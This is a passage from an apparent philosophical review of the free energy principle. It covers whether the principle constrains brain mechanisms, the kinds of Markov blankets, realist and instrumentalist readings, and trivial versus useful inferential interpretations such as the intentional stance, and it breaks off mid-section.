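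Williams (2021), in *Is the brain an organ for free energy minimisation?*, argues that one cannot derive a theory of the brain from the conditions of existence, a route Friston calls the "high road". If the route existed, the free energy principle could restrict which mechanisms a brain might have. Williams objects that the argument for it uses "every self-organising system minimises free energy" in two senses. As a description, the phrase means that one can redescribe the system's survival in those terms. This is plausibly true of everything that survives, but it has no important implications for how brains work. As an explanation, the phrase means that the system survives by minimising free energy. This would have such implications, but nobody has shown that it holds for every self-organising system.

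By analogy, every shop that stays in business takes in at least as much money as it spends over the years. That doesn't mean every such shop has a bookkeeper who compares the two amounts. Some do, but others stay in business because they sell good bread on a busy street, even though the owner has never added up the figures.

If the free energy principle constrains organisms, it must rule something out. Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, suggests a quick test of whether it does. When someone claims that organisms must do X because of the principle, one can look for a very simple thing that maintains itself without doing X. The room in the building keeps to its typical temperatures without any part that computes a prediction error, so the principle can't imply that brains have such parts.

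A more constructive proposal treats variational free energy as a constraint on the flow of energy. Some philosophers hold that a full account of a biological mechanism should include such constraints. The cylinder of a steam engine is one example, because without it the steam would expand in all directions and move nothing. Processing information takes energy, and the minimum energy that a biological sensor needs to detect a change is proportional to the information it processes. A brain that has to survive on a limited energy supply must therefore avoid wasting energy on inference.

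This would predict, for example, that neurons send no more signals than they need. But processing information takes energy in every computation, not just in inference. At body temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, whatever the bit represents. And by 1961, decades before the free energy principle, Horace Barlow had proposed that the nervous system encodes information economically. *Blankets, heat, and why free energy has not illuminated the workings* (2022), a commentary on the debate, calls the idea that the principle has a meaningful physical and neuronal interpretation "unsupported". Even on the constraint proposal, claims about real mechanisms come only with a particular theory of the brain, such as predictive coding.

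### Least action and the question "why?"

According to *On Bayesian Mechanics*, mechanics explain what a system is doing, and principles explain why. The model for this distinction is Hamilton's principle of least action, to which Friston and his collaborators often compare the free energy principle.

Suppose somebody throws a one-kilogram ball straight up and catches it at the same height two seconds later. The ball could conceivably have spent those two seconds in many ways. For each conceivable path, take the kinetic energy minus the potential energy at every moment and add it up over the flight. The total is the action, and here the real path is the one with the least. Consider paths with height h = a t(2 − t), which peak at a metres, and round gravity to 10 m/s². The action is

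S = (4a² − 40a)/3

This is smallest at a = 5, so the ball rises five metres. Newton's second law gives the same answer.

Least action therefore doesn't change the ball's path either. Physicists value it because it makes hard problems easier. For example, to find the unknown motion of a pendulum hanging from another pendulum, you can write the system's known kinetic and potential energies in whatever coordinates are convenient, then derive the equations of motion without working out the forces in the rods.

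In the building example, by contrast, we derived the steady state from the equations of motion, the surprisal from the steady state, and one of the original equations from the surprisal. The comparison works much better if a scientist proposes a generative model instead of deriving one. The model then yields equations of motion, just as a choice of energies does, and those equations may turn out to be wrong.

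Friston and colleagues have this use in mind when they deny that the principle is a falsifiable theory of how things behave. They call it "(almost) tautological". This is less damaging than it sounds, because physicists treat Hamilton's principle in a similar way. If a ball misses its predicted path, they look for a force they left out, such as the wind, rather than reject the principle. But physicists choose from a short list of energies that they have tested on many other objects. A scientist who proposes a generative model for a bacterium has far more freedom, so finding one that fits means less.

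Least action doesn't answer "why?" very well, since the ball doesn't compare paths and choose one. The free energy principle gives a different kind of answer. Friston and colleagues explain that many theories in biology are about what things must do in order to exist, whereas theirs is about what things must do if they exist.

A visitor to a harbour sees only floating ships because any that sank are out of sight at the bottom. This explains why all the ships in view are afloat, but not what keeps a particular ship up or how much more cargo it can take. Similarly, the free energy principle may explain why the things we find around us stay close to their typical states, but how a given thing does so depends on its particular mechanism.

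### Byrnes's thermostats

In a footnote, Friston and colleagues mention a suggestion that Noether's theorem is a better comparison than least action. The theorem connects symmetries in the laws of physics with quantities that never change. For example, the laws are the same in every direction, so a molecule drifting alone through space keeps its angular momentum.

Byrnes uses the same theorem, Noether's, to argue against the free energy principle. He calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology but doesn't object to it on those grounds, since every proven theorem is one too. He argues that Noether's theorem is hard to avoid, because anyone who tries to prove from scratch that the molecule keeps its angular momentum ends up more or less proving the theorem on the way. He puts the free energy principle among the mathematical trivia that never come up unless somebody brings them up, because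 he has yet to see a concrete claim about the brain's algorithms that is easier to discuss with the principle than without it.

He illustrates this with a quiz about a thermostat. What happens if its spring is sticky? What if two thermostats control one heater, which turns on only when both call for heat, or when either does? What if the heater can turn on only once an hour?

If you think of a thermostat as a switch, you can answer these questions quickly. A sticky spring makes the temperature swing more widely. If both thermostats have to call for heat, the lower setting determines the temperature, and if either is enough, the higher setting does. With the restricted heater, the room may get cold before the next hour. You can also think of each thermostat as an agent that predicts a constant temperature and acts to make the prediction come true. Two thermostats with different settings then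 make conflicting predictions, and you have to look at the wiring to find out which prediction comes true.

*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, also from 2023, answers that control theory suits systems that engineers designed, but brains and large neural networks grew or learned, so there is no simple wiring diagram to reason from. This is a fair point. As in the earlier case of a system with hidden insides, a guessed model can predict more than an unreadable list of parts. The reply's example is a dish of neurons that learned to play the video game Pong, though whether that experiment supports the principle depends on its details.

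Byrnes imagines a lizard that moves to warm places when cold and to cool places when hot. He would describe it as a reinforcement learner, an animal that learns which actions bring reward, and sees no benefit in describing it as predicting a constant body temperature. According to the reply to Byrnes, neither description is the normal one, and scientists should find out which algorithm better predicts the lizard's behaviour. The reply adds that active inference becomes a form of reinforcement learning in the limiting case where the animal's observations contain no noise. To tell the two accounts apart, an experimenter would therefore have to give the lizard ambiguous cues.

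That is a good proposal, but it would test active inference rather than the free energy principle. The reply itself distinguishes the two: the principle concerns beliefs about the present, while active inference adds beliefs about the future and a rule for choosing actions. According to the reply, it is more coherent to treat active inference as inspired by the principle than as derived from it. Byrnes does not object to the hypothesis that the cortex and thalamus together process sensory input by approximate Bayesian inference. He thinks this hypothesis, unlike the principle, could be either true or false.

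Byrnes and the reply disagree about whether it helps to put perception and action under one formula. Byrnes points out that when you wrongly predict how a ball will bounce, you then see what you should have predicted, but when you act and fail, you don't see which action would have worked. He concludes that the brain needs at least partly different algorithms for the two. The reply favors studying them together because they belong to one brain and constantly affect each other. Both can be right, but anyone looking for the circuits will need Byrnes's distinction, which the formula for F doesn't contain.

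### Theories that can be wrong

Predictive coding is a theory of how a brain might minimise free energy, and Williams lists the assumptions it adds to the free energy principle. In the theory, the brain has a layered generative model. It represents its beliefs about hidden causes as normal distributions, stored as means and precisions, and treats the causes as independent of each other in those beliefs. The theory also holds that particular circuits in the cortex carry out these tasks, and that neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust how neurons respond) help to set the precisions.

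In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston names three approximations that lead from the free energy principle to predictive coding. The mean-field approximation divides a complicated belief into independent parts. The adiabatic approximation assumes that fast changes finish before slow ones begin. The Laplace approximation treats each belief as a bell curve.

A real brain might violate any of these. Suppose you hear a voice and can't tell whether it came from in front of you or behind you. The exact posterior has two peaks. When they are far apart, the bell curve with the lowest free energy sits on one peak and misses the other, because a bell curve has only one peak. A listener whose brain worked this way should be too confident, and an experimenter could test this by asking people to bet on the direction.

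Bogacz's network also gives us predictions about a system's internal behavior. Its estimate overshoots before settling, unlike the voltage in the river circuit, although both end at the same minimum of F. Silencing the node that holds the error relative to the input should make the estimate drift back to the prior mean, as though the gauge had been removed. A neuroscientist who found nodes in a brain that responded this way would have explained something about how that brain makes estimates.

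If the neuroscientist didn't find these nodes, that would count against predictive coding but not against the free energy principle. The principle is compatible with many other generative models, algorithms and neural circuits, so its defenders could choose another. For the same reason, the principle would deserve little credit if the nodes were found. Williams doesn't deny that it may have given somebody the idea of looking for them, but the search itself belongs to what Friston calls the "low road", the ordinary empirical route to a theory of the brain.

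## Is "as if" inference a fiction, an idealisation or a fact about the system?

The free energy description might still be true even if it adds little to the dynamics. The claim that the room "believes" the courtyard is half a degree too warm could be a fiction that helps with calculations, an idealisation of something the room really does, or a fact about the room. Philosophers have defended versions of all three answers. Much of their dispute has centred on the narrower question of what kind of thing a Markov blanket is.

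### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as part of a method for reasoning about many uncertain quantities at once. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) adapts one of his examples. Movement by a burglar or a neighbour's cat can set off a burglar alarm, and so can a power surge. Knowing about the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power supply helps you estimate whether anything moved. Once you know all four, a phone call from a neighbour who heard the alarm adds no information. Those four variables are the blanket of "movement", which is a list of what to look up and doesn't surround anything.

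Bruineberg and colleagues call this a Pearl blanket. They contrast it with a Friston blanket, a physical boundary between a thing and its surroundings, such as a cell membrane. They quote Allen and Friston, who wrote that a system's existence depends on conserving its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket". They also quote the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who wrote that if the blanket breaks down, the agent disappears. What a variable represents does not depend on its Pearl blanket in this way. If you bought an alarm that ignored power surges, the blanket of "movement" would lose a member, but the movement of cats and burglars would not change.

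A knee-jerk test shows that a Markov blanket can differ from a physical boundary. A doctor taps a tendon with a hammer, neurons in the spinal cord fire, and the leg kicks. The patient's brain can also make those neurons fire by sending a command. Suppose that taps and commands each occur 10% of the time, independently, and that the neurons fire whenever either occurs. If the neurons have fired, the probability of a command is about 53%. If you then learn that there was no tap, it rises to 100%. The tap therefore provides information about the command that the neurons don't, so it belongs to the command's Markov blanket, even though the doctor's hammer is outside the patient's body.

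The blanket's location depends on how finely somebody has divided up the causes. The hammer affects the neurons only by stretching the tendon, so if you add the tendon to the list of variables, it replaces the hammer in the blanket and the boundary moves back inside the body. You can keep adding links in this way. Bruineberg and colleagues cite another author's point that there is always a cause closer to the brain, down to the chemicals at the nearest synapse.

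Once someone has chosen the variables, it is a fact about the system whether some of them screen off others, so blankets aren't imaginary. A town's average income similarly depends on where someone draws the town's edge, but once they have drawn it, the average is a matter of fact. Pearson's chemical spots failed a test for this kind of screening off, though the test can't be used to choose the variables.

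### Literalism, realism and instrumentalism

Bruineberg and colleagues describe three ways to defend the use of blankets as boundaries. A literalist holds that the world simply is a network of the kind statisticians draw, with blankets nested inside blankets. Bruineberg and colleagues nickname this view "blanket-oriented ontology". They think it could be philosophically interesting, but only as a starting assumption, because finding a blanket in a diagram of the world can't show that the world itself is such a network.

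One kind of realist accepts that the Markov blanket belongs to a description, but holds that the description picks out a real boundary. This realist has to justify choosing one description over the others. Statisticians usually prefer the simplest model that accounts for their data, but the data limit what they can find. A brain scan that averages over small blocks of tissue can't reveal a blanket around a single neuron. Some realists therefore count as real only the blankets of systems that minimise free energy. This doesn't rule out much, because Watt's governor qualifies, and researchers have treated the earth's climate and enzyme reactions similarly.

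Wiese (2022), in *Does the metaphysical dog wag its formal tail?*, replies that many theories of the mind simply assume a boundary between a creature and its surroundings, so the free energy principle is no worse off for assuming one too. That's fair, but it gives up something supporters of the principle had claimed. Ramstead et al. (2019) called their claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems "ontological" and said they were letting biological systems "carve out their own boundaries".

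An instrumentalist says only that it is useful to model the world as a network. Bruineberg and colleagues find this position "less problematic but also less interesting". Colombo (2022) argues in *Nothing but a useful tool?* that instrumentalism is more interesting and more contentious than they suggest. He also sketches how literalists and realists might answer Bruineberg and colleagues' criticisms, so classifying a view as instrumentalist, literalist or realist doesn't settle whether it is right.

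Instrumentalism is contentious partly because a tool's usefulness depends on its purpose. The best boundary for predicting where a cell will swim may not be the best one for predicting when it will divide. An instrumentalist can use both, but then can't say which is the cell's real boundary. *There is no "inference within a model"* argues that the instrumentalist version of the project isn't viable, and that neither kind of Markov blanket can settle whether the mind extends beyond the head. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* proposes a continuum from instrumental to ontological readings instead of a sharp division.

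### The scientist's model and the organism's

The word "model" causes similar trouble. Van Es (2021), in *Tools for Thought*, finds that people who write about the free energy principle use the word both for a scientist's description of an organism and for something the organism itself uses to make predictions. Van Es objects that they apply findings about the scientist's model directly to the organism, without arguing that the organism uses any such model.

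An ecologist could describe a fox's visits to a garden with a table that gives the probability of a visit for each hour and kind of weather. Even if the table were very accurate, the ecologist would need other evidence to show that the fox has something like it in its head.

Van Es accepts that the table captures something real. He thinks scientists construct generative models, but the statistical relations those models describe really exist. He is therefore a realist about the relations and an instrumentalist about the models.

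Aimone Pisano (2023), in *An instrumentalist take on the models of the Free-Energy Principle*, reaches instrumentalism by another route. Pisano starts from the premise that these models are meant to be isomorphic to their targets, with parts and relations that match one to one. It is highly unlikely that they ever are, so on this argument we have no warrant for saying that they represent their targets as they really are. But isomorphism is a very high standard for a model. The London Underground map shows the order of the stations correctly, and passengers can rely on it for that, even though it gets the distances wrong.

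The philosopher Mel Andrews holds that the principle has no target because it is only a mathematical structure. If so, asking whether it is true of brains makes sense only once somebody uses the mathematics to build a model of something.

### The literalist fallacy

Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson (2022), in *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*, reply that the principle does have a target, though a very general one. They compare it to a general model of sexual reproduction, which is about reproduction but not about wombats in particular. Adding a theory of a process, such as how a bacterium swims towards food, gives the principle a specific target, and one can then ask whether the resulting model is true of bacteria.

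Kirchhoff and colleagues mainly object to an argument they find in several instrumentalists. The argument is roughly that models based on the principle distort their targets and realism requires models to be literally true, so realism about these models is false. They reject the second premise. Scientific realists have long accepted that good models simplify, and ask only for descriptions that are at least approximately true. Kirchhoff and colleagues use the term "literalist fallacy" for inferring instrumentalism from the lack of a literal match between model and target.

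One of Kirchhoff and colleagues' examples is the Carnot engine, an imaginary heat engine with no friction or other avoidable losses. Nobody can build one, but the model gives a true upper limit on the efficiency of every real engine. An engine that takes in heat at 500 kelvin and releases it at 300 can turn at most 40% of that heat into work. They think models based on the free energy principle similarly combine real things, such as neurons and reflex arcs, with abstract ones, such as variational free energy.

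Kirchhoff and colleagues also accuse Bruineberg and colleagues of overlooking the possibility that a blanket can represent a boundary indirectly without being one. But this is very close to what Bruineberg and colleagues call realism, which they object to because somebody has to choose the variables. Kirchhoff and colleagues answer that all models need interpretation, even a scale model of a bridge, and that interpreting isn't the same as choosing arbitrarily. This is true, but engineers can compare a scale model with the bridge because they can find where the bridge ends without using the model, whereas the dispute about blankets is over where the system's boundary is.

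I think the literalist fallacy is a real fallacy, but exposing it doesn't establish realism.

Kirchhoff and colleagues conclude only that realism is "a live and tenable option". To go further, a realist has to say how the model resembles its target. Kirchhoff and colleagues say that the model and the brain both keep surprise low, and so both stay close to their typical states. The room next to the courtyard does this too, so a realist who claims only this about brains hasn't distinguished them from rooms.

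They also quote a bolder argument from Hohwy, that a system literally does approximate inference if its states come close to those it would have if it were computing exact inference, even if it doesn't calculate with probabilities. This is probably the best argument for treating inference as a fact about a system. By this standard, the river circuit literally infers as long as the waves stay the same, since its voltage settles at the correct estimate. But Hohwy measures closeness by the divergence between two probability distributions, and the circuit supplies only a mean, so somebody has to add a variance before the divergence can be measured. The argument works better for a system that supplies a measure of its uncertainty as well as an estimate.

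### The moon and the frictionless track

Kirchhoff has since extended this view to cognitive science as a whole. Introducing his book *The Idealized Mind* (2025), he compares models of the brain to the physicist's ideal gas, whose molecules have no size. Ideal gases don't exist, and in his view the brain doesn't literally compute, nor do neurons literally send messages. He still considers such models compatible with realism, because science can idealise and still aim for approximately true descriptions.

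In a commentary on the book, Friston asks whether the free energy principle contains any spherical cows, a reference to the joke about a physicist who can increase a farm's milk production, but only for spherical cows in a vacuum. He answers "yes and no". An astronomer can treat the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity, and Friston says this description is exact at the astronomer's scale, although anyone who wants to land there needs to know about the craters. He argues that neuronal dynamics can likewise be described exactly as inference at the scale of large populations of neurons.

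Some larger-scale descriptions are exact. When two rooms replaced the single room behind the wall, their average temperature followed the single room's equation exactly.

Kirchhoff answers in *Response to Karl Friston* that the moon's description is exact only for a moon in a theoretical vacuum. He compares the free energy principle to Galileo's law of equal heights. Under this law, a ball released on one side of a U-shaped track climbs to the same height on the other side, whatever the track's exact shape. Real balls fall short because of friction and air resistance, so the law holds only in an idealised model.

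Kirchhoff is right about the moon. Astronomers measure its distance to within centimetres by bouncing lasers off it, and at that precision they have to allow for its uneven shape. But he and Friston are mostly discussing different steps in the argument. Friston equates a set of equations with a description of them as inference. If the building obeys its three equations, the room's flow matches the slope of the surprisal exactly. Kirchhoff's point is about whether real things obey the equations. Real draughts, for example, are never perfectly white noise.

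An exact equivalence also works in both directions. The equation for estimating the river's level is the same as the equation for the capacitor's voltage, but this doesn't show that the capacitor is estimating, just as it doesn't show that a statistician who estimates the level is storing electric charge. Friston himself writes that the equivalence "lends itself to multiple interpretations".

### Neglecting friction and ascribing beliefs

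A reader commenting on Kirchhoff's response objects to the comparison with Galileo. Friction is a physical property, the reader argues, and a ball without it is still a physical system, but describing neurons as inferring adds meaning, which is a different kind of thing. Wolfgang Stegemann makes a similar point in a comment on Kirchhoff's introduction. He says we know what friction is and can set it to zero, but it isn't clear what we are simplifying when we say that a neuron represents something.

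Galileo's law is a good idealisation. Suppose a ball released from a height of one metre climbs to 90 centimetres. On a smoother track it might reach 95, and on an even smoother one, 98. As friction decreases, the results approach the one metre that Galileo's law predicts, and you can measure how far each track is from the ideal. There is no similar series for the room, because sealing the building against draughts would make the room's temperature follow the wall's more closely without bringing the room any closer to having a belief.

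Despite this objection, inference can be an idealisation of something physical. Suppose an experimenter has found which neurons carry an animal's estimate of the size of its food and which carry its uncertainty. She can then measure how far both are from the exact posterior, and perhaps find that they get closer when the animal looks for longer. Exact Bayesian inference would then be an idealisation of what those neurons do, just as the frictionless track is an idealisation of a real one. But she had to find the neurons first, so Kirchhoff's comparison suits a mechanism claim that somebody has already established and can't be used to establish one.

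### Inference as a useful fiction

Ramstead and colleagues say that a physical object can conform to the free energy principle without literally performing inference. They call the inference a "useful explanatory fiction" that "may or may not be entertained by the object itself". Unlike a room, a neuroscientist who models her own brain can entertain this fiction.

They also answer the charge that the principle confuses the map with the territory by mistaking features of a scientific model for features of the world. In their view, the generative model is the scientist's map, and the brain doesn't encode it. They add that claiming the brain does encode it would arguably be a real case of the confusion. They contrast the brain with the Helmholtz machine, an artificial neural network that does store a generative model, in the strengths of the connections from its deeper layers back to its sensory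 layer. They concede that much of the literature on the free energy principle describes the brain as storing a generative model in this way.

Some earlier statements were much stronger. *Answering Schrödinger's question* (Ramstead, Badcock and Friston, 2018) says that internal states "must" encode a probability distribution. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) claims to show that any living system has a Markov blanket. But *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* (2025) says only that any physical thing "looks as if it infers" the properties of its environment.

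But some of the literature's caution was there from the start. Friston points out that the founding papers are full of phrases such as "as if" and "appears to". *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* (2020) had already proposed a kind of fictionalism about neural representations, but called the result a "nuanced realist account". Kirchhoff and colleagues consider that combination incoherent.

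Fictionalism has its own difficulty, because Ramstead and colleagues also identify the flow down the slope of surprisal as "actually being the process" of inference. If inference is only this flow, the room literally infers, and there is no fiction. If inference requires more, such as an estimate that the system uses, then describing the room's behaviour as inference is a fiction, and the description's success needs explaining. In the room's case, the description succeeds because whoever wrote it chose the beliefs to match the dynamics.

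### Who makes the boundary?

Enactivists, who explain cognition through the way a living body sustains itself and deals with its surroundings, have a different objection, which is that the free energy principle takes the blanket as given. Suzuki, Miyahara and Miyazono (2022), in *Who tailors the blanket?*, point out that a cell makes its own membrane through its metabolism. It also swims towards food, which keeps the metabolism going. Under the free energy principle, a system needs a blanket before it can perform active inference, so inference can't explain where the blanket came from. The building is an extreme example, since the heat that flows between the room and the wall didn't build the wall.

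The enactivists Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer have also disputed that the principle can unify the study of life and mind. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) cite their work and a 2025 work by Nave, and note that pendulums, power grids and candles may all have steady-state descriptions. Such descriptions can't by themselves identify which systems produce their own boundaries. López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore put self-production first and treat Markov blankets and active inference as "derived modeling tools".

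Van Es and Kirchhoff, who disagree about instrumentalism, tried together to express the enactivist idea of autonomy in the mathematics of the free energy principle. They found that the mathematics captures a system's ability to distinguish itself from its environment well, but not its precariousness. A precarious system falls apart if its own activity stops. A bacterium is precarious, unlike a pebble, because it eventually loses its membrane if it starves. A steady-state distribution doesn't capture this because it describes only what happens while the activity continues.

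Defenders can point to work on how boundaries form. *The Markov blankets of life* considers how small systems with Markov blankets could assemble into a larger system with its own blanket, and Friston's simulated soup begins with unorganised particles. But in the soup, the forces between the particles assemble them, and the researcher identifies the blanket afterwards.

The enactivist objection is stronger against the claim that the principle explains life or agency than against the claim that a system infers. A phone that estimates its position from noisy satellite signals didn't build its own casing, yet it clearly seems to be doing inference. Enactivists could answer that the estimate matters only to the phone's owner, whereas a bacterium's own survival depends on what it does. That difference is important, but it concerns whom the inference is for, and a machine can make estimates for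 somebody else.

### Disagreements about the world and about the word "model"

We can separate the two by asking whether people would still disagree if they knew every physical fact about a system. In the case of the room, van Es would call the generative model a scientist's construct, Kirchhoff would call it an idealisation, and Ramstead and colleagues would call it a useful fiction. None of these views requires the room to store a probability distribution, and all of them allow that its temperature is really correlated with the courtyard's. Their remaining disagreement is about when a model should be called realistic, which further measurement could not settle.

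The word "model" causes more disputes of this kind. Friston uses it only for a generative model, so saying that a brain "entails" a model means little more than that its behaviour fits a certain probability distribution. When van Es asks whether an organism has a model, he means something that the organism uses. Friston can therefore say that it has one and van Es can deny it, even if they agree about what every neuron does.

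Other disagreements would remain if the vocabulary changed. Once somebody has chosen the variables, there are questions about the cell itself, such as whether the variables on its surface screen off its inside from its surroundings, and whether it would keep its membrane if its metabolism stopped. Whether a brain stores a generative model the way a Helmholtz machine does is a question about its connections. Changing the stored connection strengths in a Helmholtz machine changes what it generates. If some of the brain's connections play the same role, altering them should change what a person expects to see in a way that the theory can predict.

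## What separates a useful inferential reading from a trivial one?

An observer who is free to choose any mapping from physical states to beliefs can find beliefs in almost anything, including a rock. Philosophers faced the same problem with computation decades ago, and some of their solutions apply to inference better than others.

### The wall and the rock

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, claimed that on the textbook definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

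Hilary Putnam had worked out a similar argument in 1988. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets it out step by step, using a machine that alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock is never in the same total state twice, because signals from its surroundings keep changing it. So you can label all its states during the first minute A, those during the second minute B, and so on. Under these labels the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the machine does. The same method works for any machine with finitely many states and no inputs.

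You can also describe a rock warming in the morning sun as updating by Bayes' rule. Suppose the river's level stays the same while the gauge reads 2 and then 0. With the variances used earlier, the correct belief is N(0, 1) at the start, N(1, 1/2) after one reading and N(2/3, 1/3) after both. Meanwhile, the rock warms from 11 to 12 to 13 degrees. If you assign the three beliefs to the three temperatures in order, the rock's warming matches the Bayesian updates.

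Chalmers replies that a system must do more than pass through the right states once. Any state labelled A must lead to a state labelled B, however the system reached it, and the mapping must also hold for states and inputs that never occurred. The rock fails this test. If the second reading had been 4, the belief should have become N(2, 1/3), but the rock would still have warmed to 13 degrees, which stands for N(2/3, 1/3). The river circuit passes because its voltage would have settled at half of whatever the gauge showed.

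Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answered with the narrower claim that, over a limited time, every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a program running on one particular input. He concluded that nobody can explain feelings functionally. Even if he is right about feelings, his claim doesn't show that the rock performs inference. An estimate is supposed to depend on the evidence, so it matters what the rock would have done with different evidence.

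### A strip of paper

Chalmers found a gap in his own reply. Suppose a system has a memory that ends up in a different state for every possible input sequence, and a dial that stays where it is set. With a suitable mapping, the system implements every finite-state machine with the same input-output behaviour, and the mapping holds even for inputs that never arrived.

An inferential reading can satisfy Bayes' rule and still be trivial. If a pen writes the river gauge's measurements on a strip of paper, we can assign a belief about the river's level to every possible strip, such as N(2/3, 1/3) to "2, 0" and N(2, 1/3) to "2, 4". These beliefs follow Bayes' rule whatever the gauge shows. The same works for any other prior, because we can assign different beliefs to the same strips. But anyone who wanted to know the river's level would still have to calculate the belief from the measurements.

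One response is to consider how complex the mapping is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* mentions a 2019 proposal by Millhouse that favours mappings a short program can compute. A program that maps the circuit's voltage to a belief only has to copy the voltage and attach a variance of 1/2, whereas one that maps the strip to a belief has to contain Bayes' rule.

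Chalmers prefers to require more structure inside the system. In what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, each state has several components, each component has its own physical region, and the components have to interact correctly in every combination. A system could still meet this requirement trivially by copying its whole history into every component. But with three components, each copy would triple in length at every step, and after a hundred steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long. An estimator that met the requirement without such copying might have separate parts for the mean and the variance. The strip has no such parts, but neither does the river circuit, so this requirement already comes close to a mechanism claim.

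Searle conceded that a tighter definition of computation would probably rule out his example of a wall that runs the program WordStar. His deeper objection was that nothing in physics is a 0 or a 1 until somebody treats it as one, whereas a heart pumps blood whether or not anyone observes it. Chalmers grants only that observers can choose among several descriptions of a system, each of which is objectively right or wrong about the system's causal structure.

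That seems a good answer for computation, where the labels A and B are only names, but it is less convincing for beliefs, which are about something. The voltage in the river circuit could stand for a confident belief or a vague one, and both readings hold for every possible input.

### The Markov blanket trick

Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021) make a similar charge against the free energy principle in *The Markov Blanket Trick*. They see the principle as just a way to extend Bayesian inference to every domain using Markov blankets. They add that active inference presupposes successful perception and action instead of explaining them.

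Friston and colleagues openly apply the principle to any "thing" that reaches a nonequilibrium steady state. *One person's modus ponens* (2022), a published comment on the charge, also accepts this wide scope. Its title alludes to a philosophers' saying that, given "if P, then Q", one person accepts P and therefore Q, while another rejects Q and therefore P. The comment grants that Raja and colleagues' argument is valid but rejects one of its premises. It also holds that nearly all large systems have at least weak blankets, though critics dispute this.

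If we can read nearly everything as performing inference, then learning that we can read a bacterium this way doesn't distinguish it from the pond it lives in. Such a reading can still be useful, just as mass is a useful property even though every object has one. Masses are useful because they differ from object to object and we can measure them. The usefulness of an inferential reading must similarly come from its details.

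*Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (Possati, 2025) would limit the scope of the inferential reading by treating blankets as a matter of degree. It gives each point in space a number from 0 to 1, which measures how close the inside and outside are to being independent given a local boundary. This measure still wouldn't pick out the systems that infer, because the empty disks between Pearson's chemical spots were better screened than the spots.

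### When a description pays for itself

Dennett's intentional stance comes with a different test. You can ascribe beliefs and goals to a stone, but doing so is useful only if it lets you predict the stone's behaviour with less effort than physics would take. In his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", he argued that a pattern in some data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anybody has noticed it.

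Suppose you record whether your neighbour carries an umbrella each day for a year. The full list takes 365 bits. If she carries one exactly when the forecast is for rain, with 11 exceptions, then anyone who has the forecasts needs only the rule and the dates of the exceptions, which take about 70 bits. The rule amounts to saying that she believes the forecast and wants to stay dry. You can choose how accurate to be, since studying her habits more closely could remove some exceptions, but the fact that the rule saves most of the 365 bits doesn't depend on your choice.

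*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) applies this thinking to three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a thrown stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws give directly. For a thermostat, "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The third example is a network from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and informative about its moves. This network plays well without searching through future positions, so the success of the intentional stance isn't evidence that a system looks ahead.

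Orseau and colleagues then turn the comparison into a calculation. A device has a rule that maps what it has sensed and done to its next action. An agent has a goal and usually acts in the best way to achieve it. Let M_d be the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the devices under consideration, and M_g the same for agents. If both hypotheses start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

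P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypothesis, the triangle's direction depends on its previous move and the kind of cell in front of it, which allows 4²⁴ different rules. Under the agent hypothesis, the triangle heads for one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. The table gives the surprisal of each path under each hypothesis, where a lower value means the hypothesis predicts the path better.

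| Path of the triangle | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path favours the agent over the device by about 940 to 1. The path with the switch favours the agent only because the calculation allowed for agents changing their goals. Without that allowance, the agent's surprisal is 92.1 nats and the path favours the device.

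The calculation also gives a 92% probability that the randomly moving triangle is a device, but this only means that the device hypothesis predicts the moves less badly than the other one. Treating the four possible moves as equally likely at each of the 100 steps gives a total log loss of 100 × ln 4, or 138.6 nats, which is lower than under either hypothesis. A comparison like this needs a third hypothesis, that the moves have no pattern.

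The agents in these tests already know where everything is, so we learn more from the experiment about goals than about inference. The general theory also allows agents that are unsure about their surroundings and learn by Bayes' rule. One could test for beliefs by hiding a balloon behind a wall and checking whether the triangle goes there only after getting some evidence of the balloon.

The penalty for a description's complexity also depends on which computation is counted. Orseau and colleagues note that if a comparison penalizes device descriptions for computing time but ignores the planning in agent descriptions, everything may look like an agent. They suggest adding a penalty to agent descriptions to compensate.

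### Beliefs for every behaviour

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, doubt that behaviour alone can separate agents from everything else. They describe a system by its policy, which gives the probability of each action after every possible history, including histories that never happened. An observer interprets the policy by imagining a world for it, which McGregor and colleagues call a teleo-environment. This world receives actions, returns sensor readings and sometimes registers a success that the system may not be able to see. If no other policy has a better chance of succeeding at least once in that world, the observer may describe the system as believing that it lives there and wanting to succeed.

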